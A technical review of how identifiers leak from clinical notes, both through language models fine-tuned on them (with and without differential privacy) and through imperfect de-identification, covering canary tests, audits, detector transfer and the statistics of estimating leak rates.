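A model fine-tuned on clinical notes can write a patient's name even when the prompt does not contain it. Sarkar and colleagues removed identifiers from their prompts, but for 11 to 49 of 1,304 real notes, the generated version still contained an identifier from the original. Differential privacy lowered this number for some models but hardly changed it for others. However, the experiment did not control for matches that would have occurred if the model had never seen the note. At the strictest privacy setting, at least a third of the matches from Llama 3.1, the newest model tested, must have been of this kind.

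### How identifiers get into the weights

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to its probability given the text so far. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the real notes more probable. After training on Margaret Ellison's note several times, the model may be more likely to write "Ellison" in a note about chest pain and a stent, so a prompt that mentions only the illness could lead it to output her name.

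Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model, trained without differential privacy, with a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details. Of the notes it generated, 95.9% contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens from the patient's real notes. These generated notes contained text from an average of 2.81 different real notes, so the model also reproduced text from visits that the prompt did not mention.

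### What differential privacy limits

In differentially private training, the software calculates how each record would change the weights, scales the change down if it exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total. The resulting model is then about as likely to behave in any given way whether or not a particular record was in the training data. Formally, if D and D′ are two collections that differ in one record, A is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

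Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without Margaret Ellison's note has a one-in-a-million chance of writing her record number. Including the note can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million at an epsilon of 1, 55 in a million at 4, and about 3,000 in a million at 8, plus delta in each case.

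Sarkar and colleagues set delta at 1/1,304, one divided by the number of notes. This is a loose setting, because a procedure that published each note in full with that probability would satisfy the definition of differential privacy and publish one note on average.

The limit applies only to what the model learns from the records during private training. In *VaultGemma*, a report on a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) point out that private fine-tuning does not erase anything the model memorized in pretraining. It also does not protect details in the prompt. Sarkar and colleagues took their prompts from real notes without adding noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned models on real notes, but their method, Term2Note, can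 add noise to the medical terms in the prompt as well. They found that more than half the notes in a large sample from MIMIC-IV contained a clinical term that occurred in no other note.

### Counting the identifiers that reappeared

Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 Large on the i2b2 2014 corpus. They paired each note with a list of its key phrases, asking two extraction algorithms for either 100 or 200 phrases each and removing any identifiers from the results. After training, they gave the models the same lists and had them write three notes for each. They reported three counts:

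- **Affected records:** real notes with at least one identifier that reappears in the corresponding generated note.
- **Distinct identifiers:** the average number of different identifiers that reappear per affected record.
- **Repetitions:** the average number of times each of these identifiers appears.

If a note generated from Margaret Ellison's key phrases contained "Ellison" twice and "Alder Falls" once, it would count as one affected record, with two distinct identifiers and an average of 1.5 repetitions per identifier. The table shows the number of affected records out of 1,304, averaged over three runs.

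| Key phrases | Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| 100 | Llama 2 7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| 100 | GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| 200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 27 | 36 | 39 |
| 200 | Llama 2 7B | 20 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 200 | GPT-2 Large | 11 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

The shares ranged from 0.8% to 3.8%. Co-occurrence was rare. The average number of distinct identifiers was between 1.00 and 1.15 in every setting, so at most about four records per setting could have had two or more. Each identifier appeared between 1.07 and 1.78 times on average.

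These counts cover only identifiers from the note that supplied the prompt. If the model put another patient's surname into Margaret Ellison's generated note, the counts would leave it out, although it would also be a copied identifier.

The researchers tested whether leakage rose with epsilon from 1 to 8, using nine observations for each combination of model and prompt length. The rise was statistically significant in three of the six settings: GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 100 phrases, and Llama 3.1 with 200. For Llama 2 with 200 phrases, leakage fell, though not significantly. The three significant results come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a rise. In the researchers' two-sided tests, the rise for Llama 2 with 100 phrases was not significant. They did not correct for testing six settings, but the results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 would remain significant after a standard correction.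 Because the samples were small, the tests could have missed a real trend in the other settings.

### Leaks that do not depend on the training note

Sarkar and colleagues interpret much of the leakage as "an inherent artifact of the fine-tuning process". They suggest that the models already knew many of the identifiers from pretraining and that fine-tuning reinforced them. The results for Llama 3.1 with 100 phrases do not support blaming fine-tuning. If the model had learned the identifiers from individual notes, strict differential privacy should have reduced the leaks, but 27 records were affected with it and 29 without it. The similar counts suggest causes that differential privacy does not affect, such as chance, general knowledge or clues in the prompt.

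Chance alone could produce counts this large, because the categories included ages, dates and patients' names. If every generated note gave an age drawn evenly from 50 possible values, about 26 of the 1,304 would match the original. Names can also match by chance. In one of the paper's examples, the patient is called Brian Martin, the prompt supplied "Dr. Easterling", and the generated letter is signed "Martin Easterling, M.D." A search for the patient's surname would find "Martin", but here it is a doctor's first name and reveals nothing about the patient.

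In another example, the man in the original note works at "Alaska Air". The prompt contained "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it could have produced without being trained on the note. The paper links this case to a separate experiment in which the researchers left identifiers in the prompts. In that experiment, the two Llama models had 257 to 323 affected records. If the main experiment's filter missed about a tenth of the identifiers, copying from prompts could account for most of the Llama leaks in the table.

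Researchers need a control to separate these causes. They could give the same prompts to the model before fine-tuning, or hold back some notes from training and count matches for those too. If 2.1% of the training notes and 1.5% of the held-back notes were affected, training would account for 0.6 percentage points. Sarkar and colleagues report neither control, and they used all 1,304 notes for both training and generation.

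The privacy guarantee itself gives a minimum for the missing control. Let X be the expected number of affected records if each note were tested on a model trained on all the other notes but not that one. Adding up the inequality for all 1,304 notes at an epsilon of 1, with 27 as the expected number of affected records, gives

27 ≤ 2.72X + 1, so X ≥ 9.6.

At least about ten of the 27 matches would be expected even if the model had not seen the note in question. These could come from the prompt, the patient's other notes, general knowledge or chance. The true number could be as high as 27. At an epsilon of 4 or 8, the same calculation gives a minimum below one, which is too low to be informative.

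The GPT-2 results are the best evidence of memorization. With 100 phrases, GPT-2 had 15 affected records at an epsilon of 1 and 49 without differential privacy. Even this difference may not be entirely due to memorization. GPT-2 used 5.3% of the prompt's phrases at an epsilon of 1 and 24.1% without differential privacy, so its notes may have contained more text that could match.

For each of six sensitive diagnoses, Ronaghi and colleagues compared 200 patients whose notes were in the training data with 200 controls whose notes were not, matched by age, sex and number of notes. They measured how well the generated notes distinguished patients with the diagnosis from those without it, on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the prompt contained only facts such as age, marital status and occupation, the average score was 0.53 for both groups. When it contained the name,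 date of birth and appointment details, the average was 0.74 for patients in the training data, which was 0.22 higher than for the controls. Only this difference can be attributed to training on the patients' notes. It was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV.

### A guarantee for records and a count of identifiers

Sarkar and colleagues also blame the leakage on a mismatch, since the guarantee hides whether a whole record was in the training data, while the count covers single identifiers. This explains only part of the leakage, because limiting a record's influence also limits the influence of every word in it. A record number that occurs in only one note is protected. The protection weakens when k notes contain the same detail, because the limit on how much more likely that detail is to appear rises from a factor of e^ε to e^(kε). At an epsilon of 1, a surname in five notes could become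 up to 148 times more likely to appear, compared with 2.7 times for a surname in one note. At an epsilon of 8, the limit for five notes is too loose to be meaningful.

A patient's name may appear in every note in a hospital record, and doctors often copy text from one note to the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the memorized passages that were both clinically revealing and specific to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes. But the differential privacy guarantee usually applies to each note separately, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. A hospital could instead treat all of a patient's notes as one record, but this generally requires more noise for the same epsilon.

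Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, distinguish between protecting the person who contributed a record and protecting the person it describes. If several people write that Jane Doe has cancer, differential privacy can hide who wrote it, but the model may still repeat the diagnosis. In their experiments, GPT-2 models fine-tuned on court cases, emails and reviews of healthcare facilities still leaked about 3% of identifiers with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8.

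Tests of Google's VaultGemma show how much repetition affects memorization. The model's differential privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. In the blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it essentially does not learn a fact found in only one sequence but can generally provide a fact found in many. Google prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million random training passages and detected no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested 14,460 passages that each occurred at least five times in a large public text collection. The model completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size without differential privacy.

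A privacy guarantee could apply to identifiers instead of records, but software would first have to find them. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) reports that a simple version of this approach gives no meaningful guarantee if the software makes mistakes. If the software were perfect, a hospital could just redact the identifiers before training.

### Tests with planted records

A canary largely avoids the problem of chance matches, because the researchers invent the record and can choose details that are very unlikely to appear in the pretraining data or to turn up in the model's output by chance.

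Wu and colleagues planted five canaries containing invented details, such as names, addresses, dates of birth and email addresses, in a training set of about 122,000 MIMIC-IV notes, repeating each one 100 times. Three of the five reappeared in the synthetic notes without differential privacy, and none did with it at an epsilon of 8. The researchers also ranked the canaries against other possible text by how predictable they were to the model. Their rank was 1st out of 10,000 without differential privacy and 3,425th with it.

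Five canaries are too few to establish a leakage rate, since finding none of the five is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. The result is still encouraging, because differential privacy's formal guarantee offers no useful protection for something repeated 100 times.

In a larger test, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026, *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*) generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 canaries, each with a made-up drug name such as "Mabsartinib" at the end of the medication list. They divided the canaries into five groups of 20 and inserted each canary 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group. They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b.

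To measure memorization, they gave the model each canary record up to the drug name and ranked the planted name against 6,300 other made-up names. They converted its rank r to an exposure score, log₂(6,301) − log₂(r). Exposure reaches its maximum of 12.62 when the planted name ranks first, and would average about 1.44 if the ranking were random. The table shows the average exposure and the share of canaries whose drug name ranked first.

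| Method | Qwen: exposure | Qwen: ranked first | gpt-oss: exposure | gpt-oss: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Identifiers removed before training | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 paraphrased the records | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 also replaced unusual details | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
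| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

The model without fine-tuning is the control that Sarkar and colleagues lacked. Differential privacy kept exposure close to that model's level, but it also made the models worse at predicting medical records than most of the other methods did.

Under ordinary fine-tuning, both models were much more likely to write a drug name that was repeated across training records. Given the rest of the record, Qwen had a 16% chance of writing a drug name that appeared in one training record and a 99% chance of writing one that appeared in 64. For gpt-oss, the chance rose from about one in 37,000 to 69%. With differential privacy, the chance stayed below one in 100 billion for both models at every level of repetition.

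The average risk can be low even when a few patients are badly exposed. When GPT-5.5 replaced unusual details, most canaries were about as safe as they would have been without fine-tuning, but it sometimes left a drug name in place. Among the canaries repeated 16 times, Qwen had a 0.5% chance of writing one drug name, while the next most likely had a chance of about one in 100 billion.

### Why canary tests and identifier counts disagree

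Sarkar and colleagues found leaks at an epsilon of 1, while the two canary tests found little or no sign of memorization at an epsilon of 8, which gives much weaker privacy protection. These results are compatible because identifier counts include coincidences that canary tests mostly exclude. A model can write "Martin" or "57" for many reasons, but it is very unlikely to write "Mabsartinib" in the right patient's record unless it learned the name in training.

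The results of the two methods can also differ in the opposite direction. Removing names and addresses before training should greatly reduce an identifier count, but in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues it barely changed canary exposure, because the filter was not designed to remove drug names. A real patient's rare treatment could remain in the training data for the same reason.

The results also depend on whether the test examines the model or only the notes it writes. Zhao and colleagues gave the model the exact text that preceded each secret, which someone who receives only a set of generated notes cannot do. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations using movie reviews and news articles. A canary had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the generated text as from the model. The model memorized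 canaries with more unusual text better, but they left less trace in its ordinary output.

A hospital that plans to release only generated notes could therefore get a falsely reassuring result if it tests with very unusual canaries. Meeus and colleagues had more success with canaries that begin like normal text and end with something unusual. In a clinical test, such a canary might begin like a typical discharge summary and end with the rare name of an invented patient. The opening would make the model more likely to reproduce the text when writing ordinary notes, and the name would be unlikely to appear by chance.

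## Audits of de-identified notes, and errors in the sample and the gold standard

An audit of redacted notes avoids the chance matches that complicate counts on generated text, because a name still in a note must have come from the original. The result is still an estimate, because auditors usually read only a sample of the notes, overlook some identifiers, and sometimes disagree about what counts as one.

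### What recent audits found

The simplest design is to read only the de-identified notes. Neamatullah and colleagues gave 14 reviewers about 130 nursing notes each, already processed by an early version of their program, and asked them to mark only the identifiers that remained. For *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two ophthalmologists reread 480 notes that Philter had processed and found ten remaining identifiers: seven names of private clinics, one address, and two dates with typing errors such as "1//2019". These were in at most 2.1% of the notes.

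Berzi, Berényi and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, tested a detector on documents from the University of Debrecen that contained 12,472 identifiers. They replaced everything it detected with a marker, then annotated the output and found 147 identifiers left, 1.2% of the original number. Running the detector again on the output reduced this to 41 (0.3%). Most of those were fragments, often a single forename. The others came from types of document that the university could leave out of its research database because researchers had no use for them.

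The first pass caught 98.8% of all identifiers, and the second caught 106 of the 147 that remained, or 72%. If the detector's misses had been random, the second pass would have left about two identifiers rather than 41. The identifiers that remained after the first pass were harder to detect than average, partly because of spelling and grammatical mistakes in the notes.

Two features of the Debrecen test make its result look better. The ten categories covered names, addresses, contact details, identifying numbers and birth dates, but not admission dates or hospital names. The researchers also used their best model to label identifiers in the test documents before people corrected the labels, so the 12,472 identifiers exclude any that both the model and the corrector missed.

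In a comparison from November 2026, Burkin ran rule-based, neural and local language-model detectors on the same two collections of notes. The table lists the program by Neamatullah and colleagues as "deid", with the word lists its developers built for these nursing notes.

| Detector | Type | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
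|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid | Dictionaries and patterns | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Philter | Mainly rules | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn | Neural | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Neural | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |
| Language model with patterns | Local language model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Same, with a clinical recognizer | Combined | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

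The Stanford/Penn model's recall on discharge summaries is low almost entirely because of how Burkin filled MIMIC's blanks. Where the context did not show what a blank had contained, he inserted a name. The model found 41% of those names and 99% of everything else. Burkin also wrote down four predictions about his own tool before the final run. All four were correct, but he had already seen earlier results on the same notes.

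### The Texas Children's Hospital study

For *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, researchers at Texas Children's Hospital randomly drew 100 notes on 96 patients from the hospital's childhood cancer service. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 97 of the notes and none in the other three. The researchers then compared eight language models with two purpose-built systems, Stanford's TiDE and a neural recognizer from OpenMed. The table shows both systems and four of the models when given a prompt that listed the 18 Safe Harbor categories.

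| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 88% |
| OpenMed | 80.1% | 69% |
| TiDE | 75.9% | About 80% |

Six of the eight models had much higher recall than TiDE. Of the other two, GPT-oss-20B often cut its output short, and GPT-oss-120B deleted so much ordinary text that its precision was only 20%. But with this prompt, no model removed every identifier from more than 65 of the 100 notes.

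TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's details to search for, but the researchers withheld it because the language models didn't have one. They also tested all the systems on 49 of the same hospital's neurology notes, which contained mostly ordinary identifiers. TiDE had the highest recall on these notes, at 97.6% without the list and 97.1% with it. So the language models' advantage in the cancer notes came largely from identifiers that depend on context, such as pager codes and internal telephone extensions.

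The models had trouble with local names. Of the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed, 61 were hospital abbreviations such as "TCH", building names such as "Mark Wallace Tower", or department codes. When the researchers added examples of local identifiers to the prompt, the model found 48 of the 61. They had written those examples after studying the model's errors on the same notes, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

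### Identifiers missing from the gold standard

The language models in the Texas study also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. These counted as false alarms in the scoring, but many looked like real identifiers. The researchers took the ten notes where the models and the gold standard disagreed most. An expert reviewed 49 of the items in context and confirmed that all 49 were identifiers, covering 22 different terms. Marking those terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531.

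The researchers acknowledge that this procedure was biased. They chose the ten notes with the most disagreement, so these contain more local identifiers than usual. They searched only for the 22 terms, so other omissions remain. Because the candidates came from the models' own output, the corrected standard also gives those models some credit for terms they had flagged.

It is therefore unknown how many identifiers the annotators missed in the other 90 notes. In the ten notes, they missed at least 13% (227 of 1,758). These ten notes were also unusual in holding 29% of all the identifiers in the study. The annotators missed at least 4% of identifiers overall, a minimum that assumes they missed none in the other 90 notes.

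The omissions had made one prompt look much safer than it was. With the prompt that listed only the Safe Harbor categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 97.2% on the ten notes by the original standard and 84.7% by the corrected one. In both cases it had found about 1,488 identifiers, so it had missed almost all of the 227 identifiers added in the correction, which the annotators had also missed. With the prompt that named local identifiers, recall by the corrected standard was 98.0%.

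The rule in force determines whether the 227 additions are leaks. The researchers classified 209 of them as geographic data, mostly names of institutions and buildings. They argue that such names fall under Safe Harbor's catch-all last category, but Rorris and colleagues disagree. A hospital that leaves such names in its notes would count few of the Texas additions as errors.

When software marks the notes first, annotators may also miss the identifiers it missed. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,381 Stanford notes this way. A language model proposed the identifiers, two people checked each note, and a senior annotator settled only their disagreements. If the model missed a clinic's nickname and neither checker noticed, there was no disagreement to settle. High agreement between annotators who start from the same suggestions is therefore weak evidence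 that they found every identifier. The Texas annotators worked by consensus, so their study has no agreement figure.

### Moving a detector to another hospital

Burkin writes that a neural model trained on the i2b2 2014 corpus found 39% of the names in the nursing notes he used, while dictionary tools found 97%. The figures come from *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (2023), in which Moore, Ranisau and colleagues ran six detectors on six collections. The table gives the share of names, counted by word, that four of the detectors found in three of the collections.

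| Detector | Developed on | i2b2 2014 corpus | Boston nursing notes | Toronto radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (neural) | i2b2 2014 corpus | 72% | 39% | 14% |
| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | i2b2 2014 corpus | 90% | 68% | 56% |
| PyDeID (rules and dictionaries) | Boston hospital notes | 94% | 97% | 57% |
| deid (rules and dictionaries) | Boston nursing notes | 81% | 97% | 50% |

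Both tools that scored 97% were developed on notes from the hospital that supplied the test notes, so the gap between 39% and 97% is not a fair comparison of neural models with dictionaries. Philter, which also uses dictionaries but was developed elsewhere, found 68%. On the Toronto reports, which contained patients' real identifiers, PyDeID and deid found only about half the names, but the neural model still did worst. Moore and colleagues suggest that it relied on names being near the top of a document, beside the record number, as they were in most of its training notes.

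Other neural models have transferred better. The clinical recognizer that found 87% of the identifiers in Burkin's tuning notes was also trained on the i2b2 2014 corpus, although that figure covers all categories and counts any overlap as a success.

How well a detector transfers also depends on the kind of identifier. Posada and colleagues trained a small model on Stanford notes, and it found 79% of hospital names in their own test set but 39% in the i2b2 2014 corpus. In radiology reports, it found 94% of dates, 96% of ID numbers and 99% of telephone numbers. Dates and telephone numbers look much the same everywhere, while each hospital has its own names for buildings and clinics.

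In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a BERT model on discharge summaries from MIMIC and tested it on referral letters in Alberta, then did the reverse. Recall was 98% both times, almost as high as on notes from the training collection. But the same program had generated the identifiers in both collections, so the test documents were unfamiliar but contained the kinds of name and address the model had been trained on. When the researchers filled the MIMIC notes with identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, recall fell to between 75% and 83%. The leak rate for some groups of patients can therefore be higher than a hospital's average recall suggests.

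These scores also depend on what counts as an identifier. All six detectors did worse when Moore and colleagues tested them than their developers had reported. Philter's developers had deleted professions, bare years and several other categories from the i2b2 annotations before testing their tool, which may be part of the reason it scored lower in the later test.

### What a clean sample rules out

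Suppose a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no leaks. If the share of notes with leaks were p, and leaks occurred independently across notes, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a leak rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 notes in a release of a million. The upper 95% limit on the leak rate after a clean sample of n notes is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean notes.

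In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026) describe software that masks a whole Japanese note and then restores only approved expressions. Auditors read 400 of the resulting notes and found no remaining direct identifiers. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of notes could still contain one, or about 290 of the 38,841 documents in the study's main analysis. The audit did not measure leaked dates, because the researchers kept calendar dates on purpose.

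The rule assumes that the readers notice every leak. If they notice only 80%, the leak rate could be as high as about 1.25% even when they find no leaks in a sample of 300.

The rule also assumes a random sample. In the Texas study, all 49 of the unmarked items checked were confirmed as real identifiers. If the 49 had been chosen at random, this would suggest that at least 94% of the 414 unmarked items were real identifiers, but they came from ten unusual notes and often repeated the same terms. Burkin's use of the rule is sounder because he read a random sample of 100 of the MIMIC blanks that he later filled with names. All 100 had stood for a name, and he concludes that up to 3% of the rest may have stood for something else.

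A random sample can also contain too few of the riskiest documents. *Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification* describes 1,800 pathology reports before identifiers were removed. All 241 reports on cases sent in from outside contained at least one identifier, compared with 65% of the 1,559 in-house reports. A random sample of 300 would include only about 40 outside reports, and even if an auditor found no leaks in those 40, the leak rate for that group could still be about 7%. An auditor can sample more heavily from the risky group and weight the results by each group's share of the release.

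Readers can make these calculations only if the auditors describe the audit's design. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes that every release of clinical text state how the auditors drew the sample, whether two people reviewed it, what kinds of error they found, and the confidence bounds.

### Correcting a count for misses and false alarms

Reading thousands of notes is expensive, so auditors often use a program to scan for leaks. The program misses some leaks, which lowers its raw count, and reports some that are not there, which raises it.

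Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 of 10,000 released notes. Tests have shown that it flags 80% of the notes that leak and 5% of the notes that do not. If p is the true share of leaking notes, then

0.10 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p), so p = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7%.

About 667 notes leak. The scanner caught 533 of them and missed the other 133, and 467 of its flags were false. In general,

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f),

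where q is the share of notes flagged, s is the share of leaking notes that the scanner flags, and f is the share of clean notes that it flags by mistake.

When leaks are rare, the estimate depends heavily on f, the share of clean notes that the scanner wrongly flags. If f is 8% instead of 5%, the estimate falls from 6.7% to 2.8%. If f is 2%, the estimate rises to 10.3%.

An auditor can also correct a count of individual identifiers by multiplying the number of detections by the scanner's precision and dividing by its recall. But precision measured on one collection does not carry over to another. Burkin's most sensitive configuration had a precision of 54% on nursing notes and 96% on discharge summaries, which contain far more identifiers. In text that software has already cleaned, few real identifiers remain, so a larger share of the detections will be false.

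A scanner's original recall also does not apply to the cleaned notes if the scanner resembles the software that cleaned them. In the Debrecen study, the second pass caught 106 leftover identifiers. Dividing by the detector's original recall of 98.8% would have given an estimate of 107, but the actual number was 147.

A scanner that works differently from the first program has a better chance of finding what it missed. For *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a set of rules removed 100 patients' names and 73 clinicians' names. A second scan, designed to look for different patterns, found no remaining names. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a language model that searches redacted German letters for anything overlooked. The researchers treat its findings only as possible leaks and never add them to the gold standard.

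An independent scanner can still miss identifiers it isn't designed to find. Rorris and colleagues added a separate final check to their Greek software and gave it no list of hospitals, since a list shared with the software would miss the same names. The check searched only for identifiers with a recognizable format, and only seven of the 271 remaining identifiers were of a kind it looked for. It flagged two, both telephone numbers.

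The safest correction is to have people check for both kinds of error. In the example, they would check all 1,000 flagged notes, confirming 533 leaks, and read a random 300 of the 9,000 unflagged notes. If four of those 300 contained leaks, the estimate for all the unflagged notes would be about 120 leaks, and the total would be about 650. Because the 120 is extrapolated from only four notes, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 570 to 840.

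Checking with a language model can introduce new errors. When Burkin had his model review its own list of identifiers and drop any that were wrong, it rejected about a quarter of the real ones, and recall fell from 96% to 71%.

### Why scanners undercount combinations

Suppose a scanner finds 80% of leaked names and 80% of leaked towns, and its misses are independent. In 1,000 released notes that each contain a name and a town, it would find both in 640 (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%), only one in 320, and neither in 40. An auditor who does not correct for misses would understate the number of names by 20% but the number of pairs by 36%. Some of the most revealing notes would also appear in the table as having a single category. With a third category detected at the same rate, the scanner would find all three in only 51% of the notes that contain them.

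Dividing the 640 by 0.64 gives the true number of pairs only if the scanner misses the two details independently. If it tends to miss both in the same notes, perhaps because it cannot read a certain letterhead, it could find up to 80% of the pairs. If it misses them in different notes, it could find as few as 60%. A count of 640 could therefore mean anywhere from 800 to 1,067 real pairs. To narrow that range, the auditor has to measure the scanner's recall on pairs directly, using annotated notes that contain both details.

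When real pairs are rare, false alarms can turn an undercount into an overcount. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 notes keep a date, and 20 of those also keep a name. The scanner finds 80% of the dates and 80% of the names, but it also reports a name in 2% of the notes that have none. It will find about 13 of the real pairs and add about 16 false ones, reporting about 29 pairs when there are only 20. People should therefore check every reported pair before publishing the count.

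### Leaks that cluster by patient or template

The rule of three and most simple confidence intervals assume that notes are independent. But a patient's notes often repeat the same details, so a detector that does not recognize a rare surname may miss it in all of that patient's notes.

Suppose the clean sample of 300 notes came from 30 patients, with ten notes each. If one leaking note meant that all ten leaked, the auditor would really have checked only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit would be nearly 10% instead of 1%. Real notes usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

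n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of notes, m is the number per patient, and ρ (rho) runs from 0, if a patient's notes leak independently, to 1, if either all of them leak or none do. With a ρ of 0.3, the 300 notes are worth about 81, and the upper limit is 3.7%. A clean sample gives no estimate of ρ, because it contains no leaks to compare, so the auditor has to take ρ from another study or choose notes from 300 different patients.

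When a sample contains leaks, an auditor can measure the effect of clustering by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data. Burkin resampled whole patients, keeping each patient's notes together. On the nursing notes, OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of 32.9%, with a 95% interval from 26.2% to 38.8%. If the 889 identifiers had been independent, the interval would have been narrower, about 29.8% to 35.9%. The clustered identifiers provided about as much information as 210 independent ones.

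Templates create clusters of missed identifiers that span patients. In the Greek test by Rorris and colleagues, most of the identifiers left in the notes came from hospital letterheads. Hospital names survived in a recognizable form 33 times, all through two faults: the software missed the short brand names of two institutions, and it removed another institution's acronym but left all or part of the full name beside it. The researchers give a 95% interval for recall of 96.2% to 97.0%, which treats all 7,937 identifiers as independent. That interval is too narrow for predicting recall at a new hospital, because one unfamiliar letterhead could add a leak to every note. Such a fault is also easier to fix than scattered misses, since adding one name to the software's list could remove the leak from all of that hospital's notes.

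## Simulations and reader tests of surrogate identifiers

A name left in a redacted note is plainly a leak, but a name in a note with surrogates may be real or invented. Suppose software replaced every identifier in Margaret Ellison's note except her town:

> Ruth Calloway, 67, MRN 5038217, came to Brookfield Medical Center on April 2, 2021 with chest pain. Dr. Osei placed one stent. She went home to Alder Falls, Ohio, on April 5. Call her husband Martin at 555-0163 with results.

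The hospital can find the one leak in this version by comparing it with the original. An outsider sees nine identifiers and cannot directly tell that only "Alder Falls" is real.

### What a scan of the release measures

In *Is it possible to recover personal health information*, Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015) ran their de-identification software on 60 French hospital documents, most of them from the same few types, such as discharge summaries and letters. Afterwards the documents contained 2,090 identifiers, of which 199, or about 10%, were real. A scanner that flagged everything resembling an identifier would have overstated the number of leaks about tenfold.

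The scanner's total would have been about the same whether the de-identification software had found every identifier or none, because each surrogate replaces a real value. A scan of the release therefore measures how many identifiers the original notes contained, not how many leaked. Co-occurrence counts have the same problem, since almost any note with a surrogate name and a surrogate date would count as containing both categories, even if neither value was real.

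Only someone with the original notes can count the leaks. They have to compare the two versions mention by mention, because a surrogate in one note can match a real value in another by chance.

### Tests with human readers

The protection depends on how many of the leaked identifiers a reader can recognize as real. In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) estimated that surrogates could raise the effective recall of de-identification software above 99%. Effective recall counts an identifier as protected if the software replaced it or if a reader fails to notice that it is real. For example, if software finds 94% of identifiers and readers notice one in ten of the rest, 0.6% are exposed. The researchers called for more rigorous tests.

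Carrell's team published a harder test in 2020. They prepared two sets of 100 de-identified documents from 4,000 documents at two healthcare organizations, with surrogates replacing whatever a typical machine-learning detector had found. Four readers, two from inside the organizations and two from outside, then tried to find the real identifiers that remained.

| Kind of identifier | Share of leaks the readers found | Share of their guesses that were right |
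|---|---|---|
| Patients' names | 23% | 57% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Organizations | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Patients' ages | 9% | 37% |
| All | 27% | 37% |

Insiders found 32% of the leaks and outsiders found 22%. These are averages for individual readers, so several readers pooling their guesses would probably find more leaks but also raise more false alarms. The overall share found is well above the 10% that Scaiano and colleagues assume in their risk formula.

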